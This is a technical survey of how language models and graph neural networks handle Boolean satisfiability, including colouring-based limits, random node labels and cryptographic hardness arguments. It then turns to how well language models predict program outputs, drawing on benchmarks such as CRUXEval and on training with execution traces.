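Language models can write out a search step by step, but many of those tested seem to rely on statistics or to answer "satisfiable" by habit. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 formulas with at most ten variables in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025). They presented some formulas as restaurant menus, where each clause is a diner who is happy if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The models had to give an order that made every diner happy or report that none existed.

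GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with few or many clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to around 10% near the phase transition. They also did better on formulas with more satisfying assignments. These are tiny problems for a solver, because ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the models used cues such as length, since a long list of clauses usually means that a formula is unsatisfiable.

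DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did better near the transition than the other models did on easy formulas. Its accuracy barely depended on the number of satisfying assignments. In its written reasoning, it set variables one at a time, worked out the consequences and backtracked from contradictions, as a solver does. But it skipped clauses, lost track of which variables it had set, and often stopped with parts of the search tree unexplored. An answer of "unsatisfiable" after such an incomplete search doesn't prove that no solution exists, a weakness it shares with NeuroSAT's answers.

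*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas. Many scored well on ordinary measures while calling nearly every formula satisfiable. The researchers therefore used pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, similar to those from SR(n), and gave credit only if a model classified both correctly. On this measure, random guessing scores 25% and always answering "satisfiable" scores zero, though the latter would score 50% on ordinary accuracy. Models that did well on the pairs also tended to give valid assignments.

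Performance on 3-SAT fell as formulas grew, and was very limited above about 25 variables. GPT-5 and some other reasoning models did very well on the pairs even above 50 variables when each clause had two literals, a problem that fast algorithms can solve by following chains of implications. This suggests that their main difficulty with 3-SAT was searching for a solution rather than reading the formula. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

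Zhang and colleagues also asked the models how many times they had branched and backtracked. A solver's number of branches peaks near the phase transition, but the numbers the models reported did not, so they are poor evidence of an actual search. Most models gave the same answer to a formula and to its translation into a graph problem in over 80% of cases. But a model that always answers "yes" would be perfectly consistent, so consistency does not establish that a model is reasoning.

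*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) gives an extreme example of the bias. On the paper's hardest formulas, Llama3-70B claimed a satisfying assignment for 80% of the unsatisfiable ones. Even if it answered "satisfiable" for every satisfiable formula, that answer would be right 1/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 56% of the time on a balanced set, compared with 95% for NeuroSAT on its own test set. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) deals with this by requiring an assignment with every "satisfiable" answer and checking it against the clauses.

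## Which formulas can a satisfiability network not tell apart?

A message-passing network must give two formulas the same output if a simple procedure, Weisfeiler-Leman colouring, cannot distinguish their graphs. This can happen even when one formula is satisfiable and the other is not, and neither more training nor more rounds of message passing will help. It rarely happens with random formulas, so it does not explain the networks' many mistakes at the phase transition. Efficient predictors of every design also face a separate limit on computing time.

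### The colouring procedure

NeuroSAT's graph has a node for each literal and each clause. On this graph, the procedure works as follows:

1. Give every literal one colour and every clause another.
2. Recolour all nodes at once. Two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and their neighbours' old colours match, including the number of neighbours of each colour. The link between a literal and its negation counts separately from links to clauses.
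3. Repeat step 2 until a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes.

We can compare two graphs by running the procedure on both and counting the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are different. Some pairs of different graphs also have equal counts, so equal counts don't prove that two graphs are the same.

A network like NeuroSAT computes a node's next state from its current state and the sum of its neighbours' messages. All literals start in the same state, and so do all clauses. If nodes of the same colour have the same state after one round, those that still share a colour after the next round have received identical inputs, so their new states also match. By induction, nodes of the same colour have the same state after every round, whatever weights the network has learned. Two graphs with the same number of nodes of each colour therefore produce the same average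 vote, and the network gives them the same probability.

### A pair of formulas with three variables

*On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a small pair of formulas that a satisfiability network cannot tell apart. Both require x₁ = x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₂. The satisfiable formula adds x₂ ≠ x₃, and the unsatisfiable one adds x₂ = x₃. Each condition takes two clauses.

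| Condition | Clauses | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₃ | (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) | both |
| x₁ ≠ x₂ | (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) | both |
| x₂ ≠ x₃ | (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) | satisfiable formula |
| x₂ = x₃ | (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) | unsatisfiable formula |

Each graph starts with six literals of one colour and six clauses of another. In both formulas, every literal appears in exactly two clauses, so its neighbours are two clauses and its negation. Every clause neighbours two literals. The first round therefore splits neither group, and the procedure stops with six nodes of each colour in both graphs.

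Drawing a line between any two literals that share a clause shows how the graphs differ. For the satisfiable formula, the lines form a ring of six: x₁, ¬x₃, ¬x₂, ¬x₁, x₃, x₂. Making every second literal true (x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃) satisfies all the clauses. For the unsatisfiable formula, the lines form two separate triangles, one with x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ and the other with their negations. Satisfying all the clauses would require at least two true literals in each triangle, or four in total, but any assignment makes exactly three of the six literals true. The colouring cannot distinguish the ring from the two triangles because it compares only immediate surroundings, which are the same everywhere in both graphs.

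Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025) use the same idea with six variables in *MILP-SAT-GNN*. In one formula, the variables form a single ring of six, and in the other they form two rings of three. Each variable must differ from the next in its ring, which is possible in the ring of six but not in the rings of three.

Suppose a network has to predict whether each of the two three-variable formulas is satisfiable, and both are equally likely to come up. It must output the same probability q for both, so its expected Brier score is (q − ½)² + ¼, which is lowest at q = ½. The network therefore can't do better than chance, even though checking eight assignments is enough to decide whether either formula is satisfiable. It also can't find a solution to the satisfiable formula, because every literal has the same state as its negation, so there is no way to tell from the states which of the two is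 true.

### Stronger colouring procedures

Another method colours groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. A group's first colour records which of its nodes are linked to each other, and each round compares the colours of the groups formed by replacing one node. With k = 3, this is enough to distinguish the three-variable formulas, because it reveals which literals a chain of clauses connects. The amount of computation grows quickly with k, since a graph with N nodes has N^k ordered groups.

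Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that colouring groups of k nodes cannot distinguish every satisfiable formula from every unsatisfiable one, for any fixed k. For every n, there are a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula that colouring groups of n nodes cannot distinguish. The numbers of variables and clauses in these formulas are proportional to n.

Their formulas encode the problem of directing each edge of a graph so that every node has an even number of outgoing edges. Each edge is outgoing at one end, so these numbers add up to the number of edges. If the number of edges is odd, the problem has no solution. If it is even and the graph is connected, there is always a solution. For example, four nodes that all have edges to one another have six edges. If the edges between three of the nodes are directed in a cycle and their other edges are directed towards the fourth node, those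 three nodes have two outgoing edges each and the fourth has none.

The unsatisfiable partner "twists" one edge, so that it counts as outgoing at both ends or at neither. In the example, the total becomes 7 or 5, which cannot be a sum of even numbers. The twisted edge's surroundings look the same as any other edge's, and only a count over the whole graph reveals the twist. The proof uses graphs that do not break apart when a few nodes are removed, so that colouring with large groups cannot detect the twist.

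Fixing variables one at a time, as some solvers and networks do, may not break enough of the symmetry. Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that even after a number of variables proportional to n have been fixed, a network limited by ordinary colouring may be unable to determine whether the remaining formula is satisfiable.

### Regular, planar and random formulas

In a 3-regular formula, every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. Ordinary colouring stops at once on these formulas, so a network must give the same probability to all those with the same number of variables. Deciding whether they are satisfiable is still NP-complete, because any 3-SAT formula can be rewritten as a 3-regular one with the same answer. The best a network can do is output the base rate for each size. This may still score well on a random sample, since 3-regular formulas have only two clauses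 per variable, so almost all of them are probably satisfiable.

A formula is planar if its graph can be drawn without edges crossing. Colouring groups of four nodes distinguishes any two planar formulas that differ in more than the names of their variables and the order of their clauses. Satisfiability is NP-complete for planar formulas too.

Random formulas are irregular enough for ordinary colouring to work well. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove this for formulas built from a random graph whose edges join literals that share a clause. For large enough n, the colouring distinguishes such a formula with n literals from every other with probability at least 1 − n^(−1/7). Random 3-SAT is a different model, and their evidence for it comes from experiments.

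### Measurements on competition formulas

The experiments test whether a network limited by ordinary colouring could output a satisfying assignment. Literals with the same colour have the same state, so the network must give them the same truth value. The researchers took satisfiable formulas, added clauses that force same-coloured literals to be equal, and ran a solver. If the extended formula is unsatisfiable, no such network can produce a satisfying assignment for the original.

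Random 3-SAT formulas passed after about three rounds of colouring, even with 5,000 variables. Other formulas encode a search for a group of mutually linked nodes in a random graph, and 4% of the smallest set of these failed. A typical cause is two nodes that each link to all the other members of the group but not to each other. The two nodes get the same colour, but a solution can include only one of them.

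Formulas from the SAT competitions of 2020 to 2025 failed much more often. Of 448 satisfiable formulas, 234 (52%) passed and 214 failed. Another 72 timed out after an hour. Failures occurred in 38 of the 69 families, including scheduling, cryptography and graph colouring. Some of these failures may not be genuine, because in seven families all the failing formulas have exactly 59 recorded rounds. This looks like a cap, and more rounds might have separated more literals.

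The test is also a poor guide to whether a network can predict satisfiability. For example, (v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) requires the two variables to differ, but all four literals have the same colour, so the formula fails the test. Yet every formula with two variables and two two-literal clauses is satisfiable if each literal appears once and no clause contains a variable and its negation. A network could therefore learn to answer "satisfiable" with certainty without being able to output an assignment. The competition results show that real formulas contain a lot of symmetry, but not how often that symmetry makes a satisfiable formula look like an unsatisfiable one.

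### Random node labels

A simple way around the colouring limit is to start each node with random numbers as part of its state. In the three-variable example, suppose that each literal starts with a random number and repeatedly passes on the largest number it has received through the clauses. In the ring, all six literals end up with the same number. In the two triangles, x₁ and ¬x₁ end up with different numbers, which shows that the formula is unsatisfiable.

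In *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) proved that message-passing networks with random labels can approximate any function of graphs up to a fixed size that does not depend on the order of the nodes, including satisfiability. For any such function, error ε and failure probability δ, some network of this kind computes the function to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

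They also tested the method on 600 pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that ordinary colouring cannot distinguish. A standard network was right 50% of the time, because it must give both formulas in a pair the same answer. The same network with random labels was right 97% to 98% of the time, depending on how the labels were distributed. A network that works on groups of three nodes reached 99.7%, but for a 50-node graph it has to store about 1.25 million numbers, compared with 3,200 for the network with random labels.

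Random labels make a network harder to train. The network with labels needed more than 100 passes through the training data, whereas the one that works on groups needed about 10, and it was very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In a second experiment, half of the pairs could be distinguished without random labels. A network whose starting states were entirely random got less than 60% of that half right, because the labels had replaced the information about which nodes were literals and which were clauses. Making only half of each starting state random solved this problem.

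Another drawback is that the prediction becomes random, so the same formula might get 0.6 on one run and 0.7 on the next. Averaging over many runs makes the output more stable but multiplies the computing time.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and the network may have to be very large. Cardillo and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite set of formulas, but a large enough network could do this by memorising the answers. They also show that random labels are unnecessary if the colouring already gives every variable and every clause in each formula its own colour.

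### Expressive power and computing time

The colouring cannot distinguish some formulas that are easy to solve, but it can distinguish some that are hard to solve. Peltonen and Wattenhofer call it a common misconception that networks fail to distinguish some formulas because satisfiability is NP-complete.

| Formulas | Can colouring distinguish them? | Difficulty of deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
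| Three-variable pair | Only with groups of nodes | Trivial |
| Edge-direction puzzles | Not with groups of any fixed size | Easy: count the edges |
| 3-regular | Not with single nodes | NP-complete |
| Planar | Yes, with groups of four | NP-complete |
| Random 3-SAT | Almost always | Hard in practice near the phase transition |

Random labels can remove the colouring limit, but they do not make a hard computation fast. If a standard cryptographic assumption is true, there are formulas on which no efficient predictor does noticeably better than chance.

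### Formulas that hide a pseudorandom generator

A pseudorandom generator G is a fast program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. Here the seed has n bits and the output has 2n. G is secure if every efficient test (one that runs in polynomial time and may make random choices) accepts outputs of G and truly random strings with almost the same probability. The difference δ between the two probabilities must be negligible, meaning that for every constant c, δ is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough.

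For any string y of 2n bits, one can quickly write a formula F(y) that is satisfiable exactly when y is an output of G. It has a variable for each bit of the seed and for each gate in a circuit that computes G. A few clauses make each gate's variable take the right value. For a gate that computes c = a ∧ b, they are

(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c).

Single-literal clauses then fix the output bits to y. A satisfying assignment contains a seed that produces y.

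A fair coin toss determines how each formula is drawn. On heads, the formula is F(G(s)), where s is a random seed, and it is satisfiable. On tails, the formula is F(r), where r is a random string of 2n bits. G has at most 2ⁿ outputs among the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so F(r) is satisfiable with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The base rate of satisfiable formulas is therefore almost exactly one half.

Now take any efficient predictor. Let a be the probability that it answers "satisfiable" after heads, and b the probability that it does so after tails. Writing down F(y) and running the predictor is an efficient test of y, so a − b is at most δ. After heads, the predictor is right with probability a. After tails, it is right with probability at most 1 − b + 2⁻ⁿ, where the last term allows for the rare random string that happens to be an output. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

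½a + ½(1 − b + 2⁻ⁿ) ≤ ½ + δ/2 + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹,

which exceeds one half by only a negligible amount.

The same argument works for stated probabilities. Let q be the predictor's output. An efficient test can say "yes" with probability (1 − q)², so the average of (1 − q)² after heads is at most δ below its average after tails. Ignoring the rare mislabelled strings, the expected Brier score is then at least

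½ × average of [(1 − q)² + q²] − δ/2 ≥ ¼ − δ/2,

with the average taken over random strings, because (1 − q)² + q² is never less than ½. The mislabelled strings can lower this bound by at most 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. Always answering 0.5 is therefore essentially the best possible strategy for an efficient predictor, although whoever drew the formula knows the answer almost for certain.

Training does not help a network tell these formulas apart. Anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like, but if generating them and training on them takes polynomial time, the whole procedure is still an efficient test, and the proof covers all such tests. It therefore applies to random labels, larger architectures and language models, as long as the total computation is polynomial. It does not apply to a solver that tries all 2ⁿ seeds, and it gives no accuracy limit for formulas of any particular size.

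Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. A polynomial-time solver would break all of them, so a proof that they exist would also show that no such solver exists. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) analyses OpenAI's 2026 algorithm for counting satisfying assignments. The algorithm's running time, like that of Anthropic's, does not grow exponentially. It is still far more than polynomial, so the algorithm does not contradict the assumption that secure generators exist.

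### Feige's hypothesis

The generator argument applies to specially constructed formulas. For random 3-SAT, the best-known assumption is Uriel Feige's 2002 hypothesis that no polynomial-time refutation algorithm exists when the number of clauses per variable is a constant, however large. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) defines a refutation algorithm as one that answers "satisfiable" for every satisfiable formula and "unsatisfiable" for most random formulas above the phase transition.

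The hypothesis does not limit average accuracy, so even an accuracy of 99% would not contradict it. At ten clauses per variable, almost all random formulas are unsatisfiable, so always answering "unsatisfiable" is right nearly every time. That rule is not a refutation algorithm, because it is wrong about the rare satisfiable formulas. The forests and networks that are right 70% to 80% of the time at the phase transition also call some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable, so the hypothesis does not apply to them.

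The known polynomial-time algorithms can only refute formulas with far more than a constant number of clauses per variable. According to *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021), they need about n^1.5 clauses for n variables, although short certificates of unsatisfiability usually exist from about n^1.4. Researchers have proved the hypothesis for some restricted classes of algorithm, but not for all polynomial-time algorithms. In October 2026, Chan and Xu's *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* disproved the corresponding hypothesis for a quantum version of the problem, using a property of quantum constraints that ordinary clauses lack.

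If Feige's hypothesis is true, it limits what a predictor can guarantee at the phase transition. Suppose an efficient algorithm never called a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable and refuted 5% of random formulas at the transition, whatever their size. One could then divide a random formula with 22 times as many clauses, about 94 per variable, into 22 blocks. Refuting any one block refutes the whole formula, and the chance of refuting at least one is 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%. Feige's hypothesis rules out such a refutation algorithm. The same reasoning works for any fixed percentage above zero, with more blocks if necessary. An efficient network could therefore still be very accurate at the transition, but it could guarantee that its "unsatisfiable" answers were correct only if it gave almost none of them on large formulas.

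## How well do language models predict what a program outputs?

Leading language models usually predict a short program's output correctly if they can reason step by step first, but they are wrong more than half the time if they have to answer almost immediately. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 short program runs. It predicted 93% of the outputs correctly with a high reasoning setting and 46% with a minimal one.

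Predicting a program's output differs from predicting satisfiability in two ways. The output can be any number, string or list, so a blind guess is usually wrong. A model can also find the output in an obvious way, by following the program line by line, although its answer becomes less of a prediction the more it does this.

### Answering at once and working through the steps

Output prediction means stating what a program returns on a given input without running it. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, give an example that GPT-4 got wrong. With the variables renamed, it is:

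```python
def f(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        xs.append(xs[i])
    return xs
```

The input is the list 2, 6, 1, 3, 1. In Python, negative positions count from the end of a list, so xs[-1] is the last item. The list has five items, so i takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1. For each value, the function copies one item to the end.

| i | Item copied | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
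| −4 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 |
| −3 | 3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 |
| −2 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 |
| −1 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6 |

GPT-4 answered 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1, which is wrong because the positions refer to the list as it grows. The answer would be right if they referred to the original list, since the loop would then copy that list's last four items in order. The code seems to do this at first glance, and a reader has to track the growing list to see the mistake.

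A model that answers immediately can use only a fixed amount of computation for each word or number it writes. A model that works through the steps writes something like the table and copies the answer from the last row, in effect running the program slowly. The two approaches overlap when the output itself records the intermediate states, as it does in this example, where each new item depends only on items already in the list. Gu and colleagues chose functions that a person could work through without remembering more than the output.

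### From scratchpads to CRUXEval

In 2014, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained neural networks to read short programs and write their outputs. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. For Python programs, the scratchpad listed the lines as they ran and the values of the variables. This made the final answers more accurate.

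CRUXEval became the standard test. To build it, Gu and colleagues had a language model write about 102,000 Python functions, each using a function from Python's standard library, along with inputs for them. They removed functions that needed hard arithmetic or a lot of memory and kept only those a good programmer could work out in about a minute. They then picked 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long.

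On CRUXEval, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned first. The best open models reached 44% with direct answers. Models that were better at writing code were not always better at predicting its output. WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama trained further on data in the style of GPT models, scored 73% on a code-writing test, up from Code Llama's 54%, but did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval.

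### Frontier models in 2026

By 2026, models with reasoning could predict the outputs of most short, simple programs, and some scored 99% or 100% on sets of them. Chen and colleagues therefore used longer programs, mostly solutions to contest problems, with some textbook algorithms and one library routine. They gave the models no tools and no way to run code. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for final outputs on short runs, and the last two are for the values of several variables partway through a loop on a longer run.

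| Model | Output, with reasoning | Output, without | Mid-loop values, with reasoning | Mid-loop values, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 46.2% | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 19.2% | 52.8% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | – | 36.2% | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead without reasoning is hard to interpret because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows minimal reasoning, while the other two models had reasoning turned off. The mid-loop questions use longer inputs than the output questions and also ask for several values in an exact format. With the same longer inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right final output 77% of the time, so run length alone does not explain its lower score on mid-loop values.

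All the models did very badly on the library routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the others got none right. Results from one routine are weak evidence about library code in general.

### Programs of different kinds

Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of program. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from 2024 and early 2025 on a new collection of 1,160 problems in eight categories. The aim was to see whether a language model could replace running a program when that would be slow, risky or impractical. The table gives the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at answering directly.

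| Type of problem | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs (from a set in seven languages) | 88 | 96 |
| Contest programs | 82 | 82 |
| Whole code repositories | 57 | 62 |
| Scientific computing | 62 | 63 |
| Slow algorithms | 35 | 41 |
| Python programs with bugs | 51 | 62 |
| C++ programs with bugs | 9 | 17 |
| C++ programs whose output depends on the compiler | 13 | 18 |
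| Checking proofs in the Lean language | 18 | 34 |

These scores are not all percentages of correct answers. On buggy programs, for example, a model receives partial credit if its predicted error message resembles the real one.

On proof checking, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, scored 40 with direct answers, more than twice Claude's score. Lyu and colleagues found that stronger models looked for errors and often reported ones that did not exist, while smaller models tended to assume that a proof was correct. Half of the proofs were correct.

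Some of these problems involve more than logical uncertainty. A C++ program's output may depend on the compiler as well as the program's text. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difficulty in code from 744 real software projects. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted the result of a single C statement less than 30% of the time, and calls to outside libraries were among the hardest statements to predict. If a model has not seen a library's code, its uncertainty about what the library returns is partly due to missing information.

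### Programs in a language with changed rules

A model might predict outputs well only because it has seen many similar programs. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing what the symbols mean. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language and gives the model formal rules for running each kind of statement. In one version, familiar symbols swap meanings, so + subtracts and < means "greater than". In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replace the usual ones.

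The study tested eleven models, the newest of which were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of short, human-written programs for which the model correctly predicted the final value of every variable.

| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
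| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |

Swapping meanings lowered accuracy more than introducing new symbols did, so the main problem for the weaker models was interference from what they had already learned. However, QwQ scored 71% on swapped meanings when given the same rules in a different notation, so its 7% does not show that it was incapable of following unfamiliar rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy barely fell, except on much larger, randomly generated programs, where it was 69% with the usual meanings and 39% with swapped ones.

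The models did far worse when they had to write out the complete run, naming every rule applied and giving the values of the variables after each step. Only four models got any run completely right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, at 35%. The programs were the same short ones as in the table, with a median of 20 steps, but a single wrong rule made the whole answer wrong. Gemini almost always got the final values right but usually couldn't reproduce the formal steps that lead to them. It may have taken larger steps, as a person does when adding 1 to a variable without citing the rule for addition.

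In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule an error would break. The models still did especially badly when symbols had new meanings, even though the answers were very short, so the difficulty does not come only from writing out long runs.

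### Running forwards and reasoning backwards

In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) present DexBench, a benchmark that pairs two tasks on each of 445 Python programs. In the first, a model predicts exactly which lines will run on a given input. In the second, it changes the input so that the program takes a branch it did not take before. They argue that doing both tasks correctly is better evidence of understanding than doing only one.

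The 13 models tested range up to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini. The table's last column is the product of the two separate success rates, which is how often a model would do both tasks correctly if success on one were unrelated to success on the other.

| Model and programs | Lines predicted | Branch reached | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, from CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
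| GPT-5 Mini, from CRUXEval | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from CRUXEval | 67.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, harder programs | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, harder programs | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% | 30.0% |

The last two columns are almost equal, so the joint score adds little to the separate scores. This is somewhat surprising, because if a model understood some programs and not others, it should succeed at both tasks on the same program more often than the table shows.

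The second task was much easier than the first on the harder programs, probably because any input that reaches the branch is correct, whereas the list of lines has to be exactly right. Finding such an input often doesn't require working out everything else the program does.

### Training on execution traces

An execution trace is a record of a program's run, usually the line that ran at each step and the values of the variables afterwards. Any program that runs can supply one, so training data is plentiful. Meta's Code World Model (2025) trained on traces from the Python interpreter and on records of AI agents working in software environments. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison from that project on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Adding Python traces to its training raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The gain in prediction did not carry over to SWE-bench Verified, a test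 of fixing real software problems, where its score went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

According to *Debugging code world models* (2026), the Code World Model correctly predicts 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs. Text strings make up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. Some other failures occur because the model reaches its answer length limit before completing the execution trace.

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models on traces in ordinary language:

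1. They recorded line-by-line traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest solutions.
2. A language model turned each trace into an explanation in plain English, which could summarise a long loop in a sentence. They discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output.
3. They trained other models to write these explanations, given only the program and its input.
4. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one.

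The first three steps raised the CRUXEval score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 48.5% to 75.5%. Traces still helped when the researchers added reinforcement learning. On contest programs, the same model then predicted 79.7% of outputs correctly with traces and 75.7% without them.

Maimon and colleagues used the predictions to improve the models' own code. A contest problem usually comes with a few sample inputs and their correct outputs, while hidden tests decide whether a solution passes. The model writes a solution, predicts what it will print on each sample input, compares the predictions with the correct outputs, and then submits or revises the solution. On one set of problems, a version of the Code World Model trained to do this solved 63.2%. It solved 65.3% with real test results instead of predictions, and a version trained only to solve problems, without this feedback, solved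 60.8%. The predictions therefore provided about half the benefit of running the code.

This procedure works only if the predictions are accurate. When the original Code World Model used it without the extra training, its success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. Maimon and colleagues observed that the model often predicted outputs wrongly and did not use the feedback.

Short contest programs are easy to run, so the method would be more useful for code that takes hours to run or is hard to set up. Maimon and colleagues have not tested it on such code, and they name heavy arithmetic as its main weakness.

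### Errors in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can find the step where its prediction went wrong. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on 427 programs with 12 inputs each. Two of each program's inputs were invalid, and the models had to recognise this. Success rates ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

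The researchers read the reasoning behind every failure and sorted the errors into nine types. Nearly half of the about 1,420 failures on valid inputs were computation errors.

| Type of error | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | about 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Running a loop that should never start |
| Misreporting the result | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" and then writing "aaayyyaab" |
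| Missing check | 99 | Treating 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | Getting the length of a string wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging two different characters to be equal |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Giving the wrong value for a cryptographic hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Inventing large numbers instead of calculating them |

The ninth type of error was skipping statements, such as updates to a variable inside a loop. Wholly made-up content was rare. Most errors were slips that a careful person might make when tracing a program by hand, and they usually occurred in simple statements such as assignments and sums. The models failed almost twice as often on extreme inputs, such as very long lists or very large numbers, as on typical ones.

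Abdollahi and colleagues also gave the models reliable intermediate results from a tool, which corrected 58% of the computation errors. The answers become more accurate because the tool carries out part of the computation that the model would otherwise have to predict.

### Forecasting a computation or carrying it out?

A forecast should take less work than finding out the answer, and few of these results meet that standard. A model that writes out every step is carrying out the computation, much less efficiently than a computer would. Gu and colleagues accepted only functions that run in under two seconds, and most of them probably take a tiny fraction of that. After a full trace, the main uncertainty is whether the trace contains a mistake.

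An agent that can run code may not need to predict outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, point out that such an agent can solve any output-prediction problem with a few tool calls. They instead test agents on programs with missing parts, which cannot run until they are complete.

Direct answers are closer to forecasts because the model answers without writing out the intermediate steps. But these benchmarks measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a model that is right 46% of the time is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

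A third possibility is to find a shortcut. One of the contest programs that Chen and colleagues used goes through a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. Its longer input is 01 repeated 501 times. After 2, 4, 6 and 8 characters, the total is 2, 6, 12 and 20, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. Extending this pattern to all 1,002 characters gives the correct total, 501 × 502 = 251,502.

Someone who works through only eight characters and guesses the rest is making a real forecast, because the pattern could break. A short proof that the pattern continues would remove the uncertainty without running the loop 1,002 times. A model would get the same score whether it reached the right answer by tracing every step, extending the pattern or proving it. Asking for the total partway through does not separate these methods either, because the pattern also gives the correct total after 501 characters,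 63,250 (250 × 251 for the first 500 characters, plus 500 for the next).

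## Why does output prediction fail on long computations?

Output prediction fails on long computations for two main reasons. A model that writes out each step can slip at any of them, and a model that answers immediately can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Chen and colleagues gave models a shorter and a longer run of the same Python programs. In 2,397 such pairs, the model was right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one 528 times, and the reverse happened only 147 times. (The longer inputs could also lead to larger numbers or longer answers, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.)

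### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability 1 − e, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever corrects them. It then completes n steps correctly with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, the model succeeds 37% of the time after 100 steps and half the time after about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula in which the success rate falls to s after ln s / ln(1 − e) steps, or roughly 0.69/e steps for s = ½.

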